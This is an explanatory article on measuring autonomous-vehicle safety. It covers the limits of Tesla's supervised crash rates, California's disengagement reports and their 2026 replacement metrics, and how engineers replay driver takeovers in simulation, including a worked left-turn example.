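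All these collision rates describe the software and a supervising driver together. Tesla itself lists the driver's ability to take over and the monitoring system among the reasons the rates are low. The rates are therefore relevant to someone deciding whether to buy a supervised car, but they can't show that the same car would be safe with nobody watching, because they leave out the crashes that drivers prevented.

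In a June letter to the US road-safety regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading. The letter also blamed gaps in the regulator's own data collection. Independent researchers could test the claims much better if they had mileage and collision data by weather, time of day and junction type.

### California's disengagement reports

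From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements every year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take immediate control. It was tempting to score a company by dividing its test miles by its disengagements.

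That score could be badly misleading. Suppose two companies use identical software that needs a takeover every 1,000 miles downtown and every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs. If one company tests only downtown and the other only in the suburbs, the first will look 20 times worse. Companies could also improve their score by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which might make the testing more dangerous.

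Comparing disengagements with crashes doesn't solve the problem. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of one crash for every 178 disengagements. If that changed to one in 300, the cars might have become safer, or their drivers might have started taking over more often for minor reasons.

The reports also left out much of the driving. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), they didn't cover simulation, testing outside the state, Level 2 systems such as FSD, or driving under a deployment permit, which companies need to run a commercial service. The DMV said it hadn't designed the reports for comparing companies.

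California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April 2026, some of which took effect later. The rules replace disengagement reports with more specific ones.

| New report | What counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the software driving reliably | Possibly a bad decision by software that is working normally |
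| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | A car that blocks the road for ten minutes and then drives on |
| Hard braking in testing | The car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second | Roads with limits below 35 mph (56 km/h), including many narrow streets |

Companies must also report their miles during both testing and deployment, so outsiders can calculate rates. They must report crashes under either permit, in the federal format.

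The definitions still leave out some stops and may leave out some takeovers. At most about 60 of the 1,593 long stops by Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut would have counted as immobilizations, because the cars resumed driving by themselves after the rest. An early takeover at a left turn might also go unreported if the software misjudged the gap but was otherwise working normally. Drivers of Level 2 cars won't find their own software in the state's figures, because the reports cover only companies with a testing or deployment permit.

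### Replaying a takeover in simulation

A takeover count can't show what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Engineers can try to find out by replaying the event:

1. They load the recorded positions and speeds of the car and everything around it into a simulator.
2. They start the software shortly before the takeover and remove the driver's braking and steering.
3. They let the scene continue and check whether the car hits something, breaks a traffic rule or only waits too long.

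This can separate necessary takeovers from merely cautious ones. Olleja and colleagues did much the same when they removed the real drivers' braking from their 38 near-crashes. Engineers can also replay old takeovers with a new software version before releasing it.

The simulation's main weakness is predicting how others on the road would behave. The recording shows how they responded to the human driver's actions. If the simulated car does something else, engineers have to guess how other road users would react.

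Suppose a self-driving car starts a left turn when an oncoming car is 45 m away and travelling at 50 km/h. The turn takes about 3.5 seconds, but the oncoming car will arrive in 3.2. The supervising driver brakes at once, so the oncoming driver has no reason to slow down. If a simulated replay removes the braking but keeps the oncoming car at its recorded speed, the oncoming car hits the rear of the turning car.

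If the simulated oncoming driver instead reacts after 1 second and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the oncoming car arrives after 3.8 seconds and misses by about 0.3 seconds. The same takeover now counts as preventing a near miss rather than a crash, only because the engineers assumed something different about the other driver. If that driver had been looking at a phone, the first result would have been right.

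Some studies simulate takeovers rather than replay real ones. Xu and colleagues modelled traffic approaching motorway road works, with simulated drivers taking over when the software disengaged. A simulated driver's performance may drop after a takeover and then recover at a fixed rate. Adding automated cars reduced conflicts involving a single vehicle but increased those involving several. The model helps identify which assumptions matter, but it can't show how often real drivers would cope.

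Like the ADAS-TO clips, replays leave out the cases where the driver should have stepped in and didn't. Engineers would have to look for these cases separately, among crashes and hard braking. For the takeovers it replays, a company could publish how many results change when the simulated drivers react half a second earlier or later.
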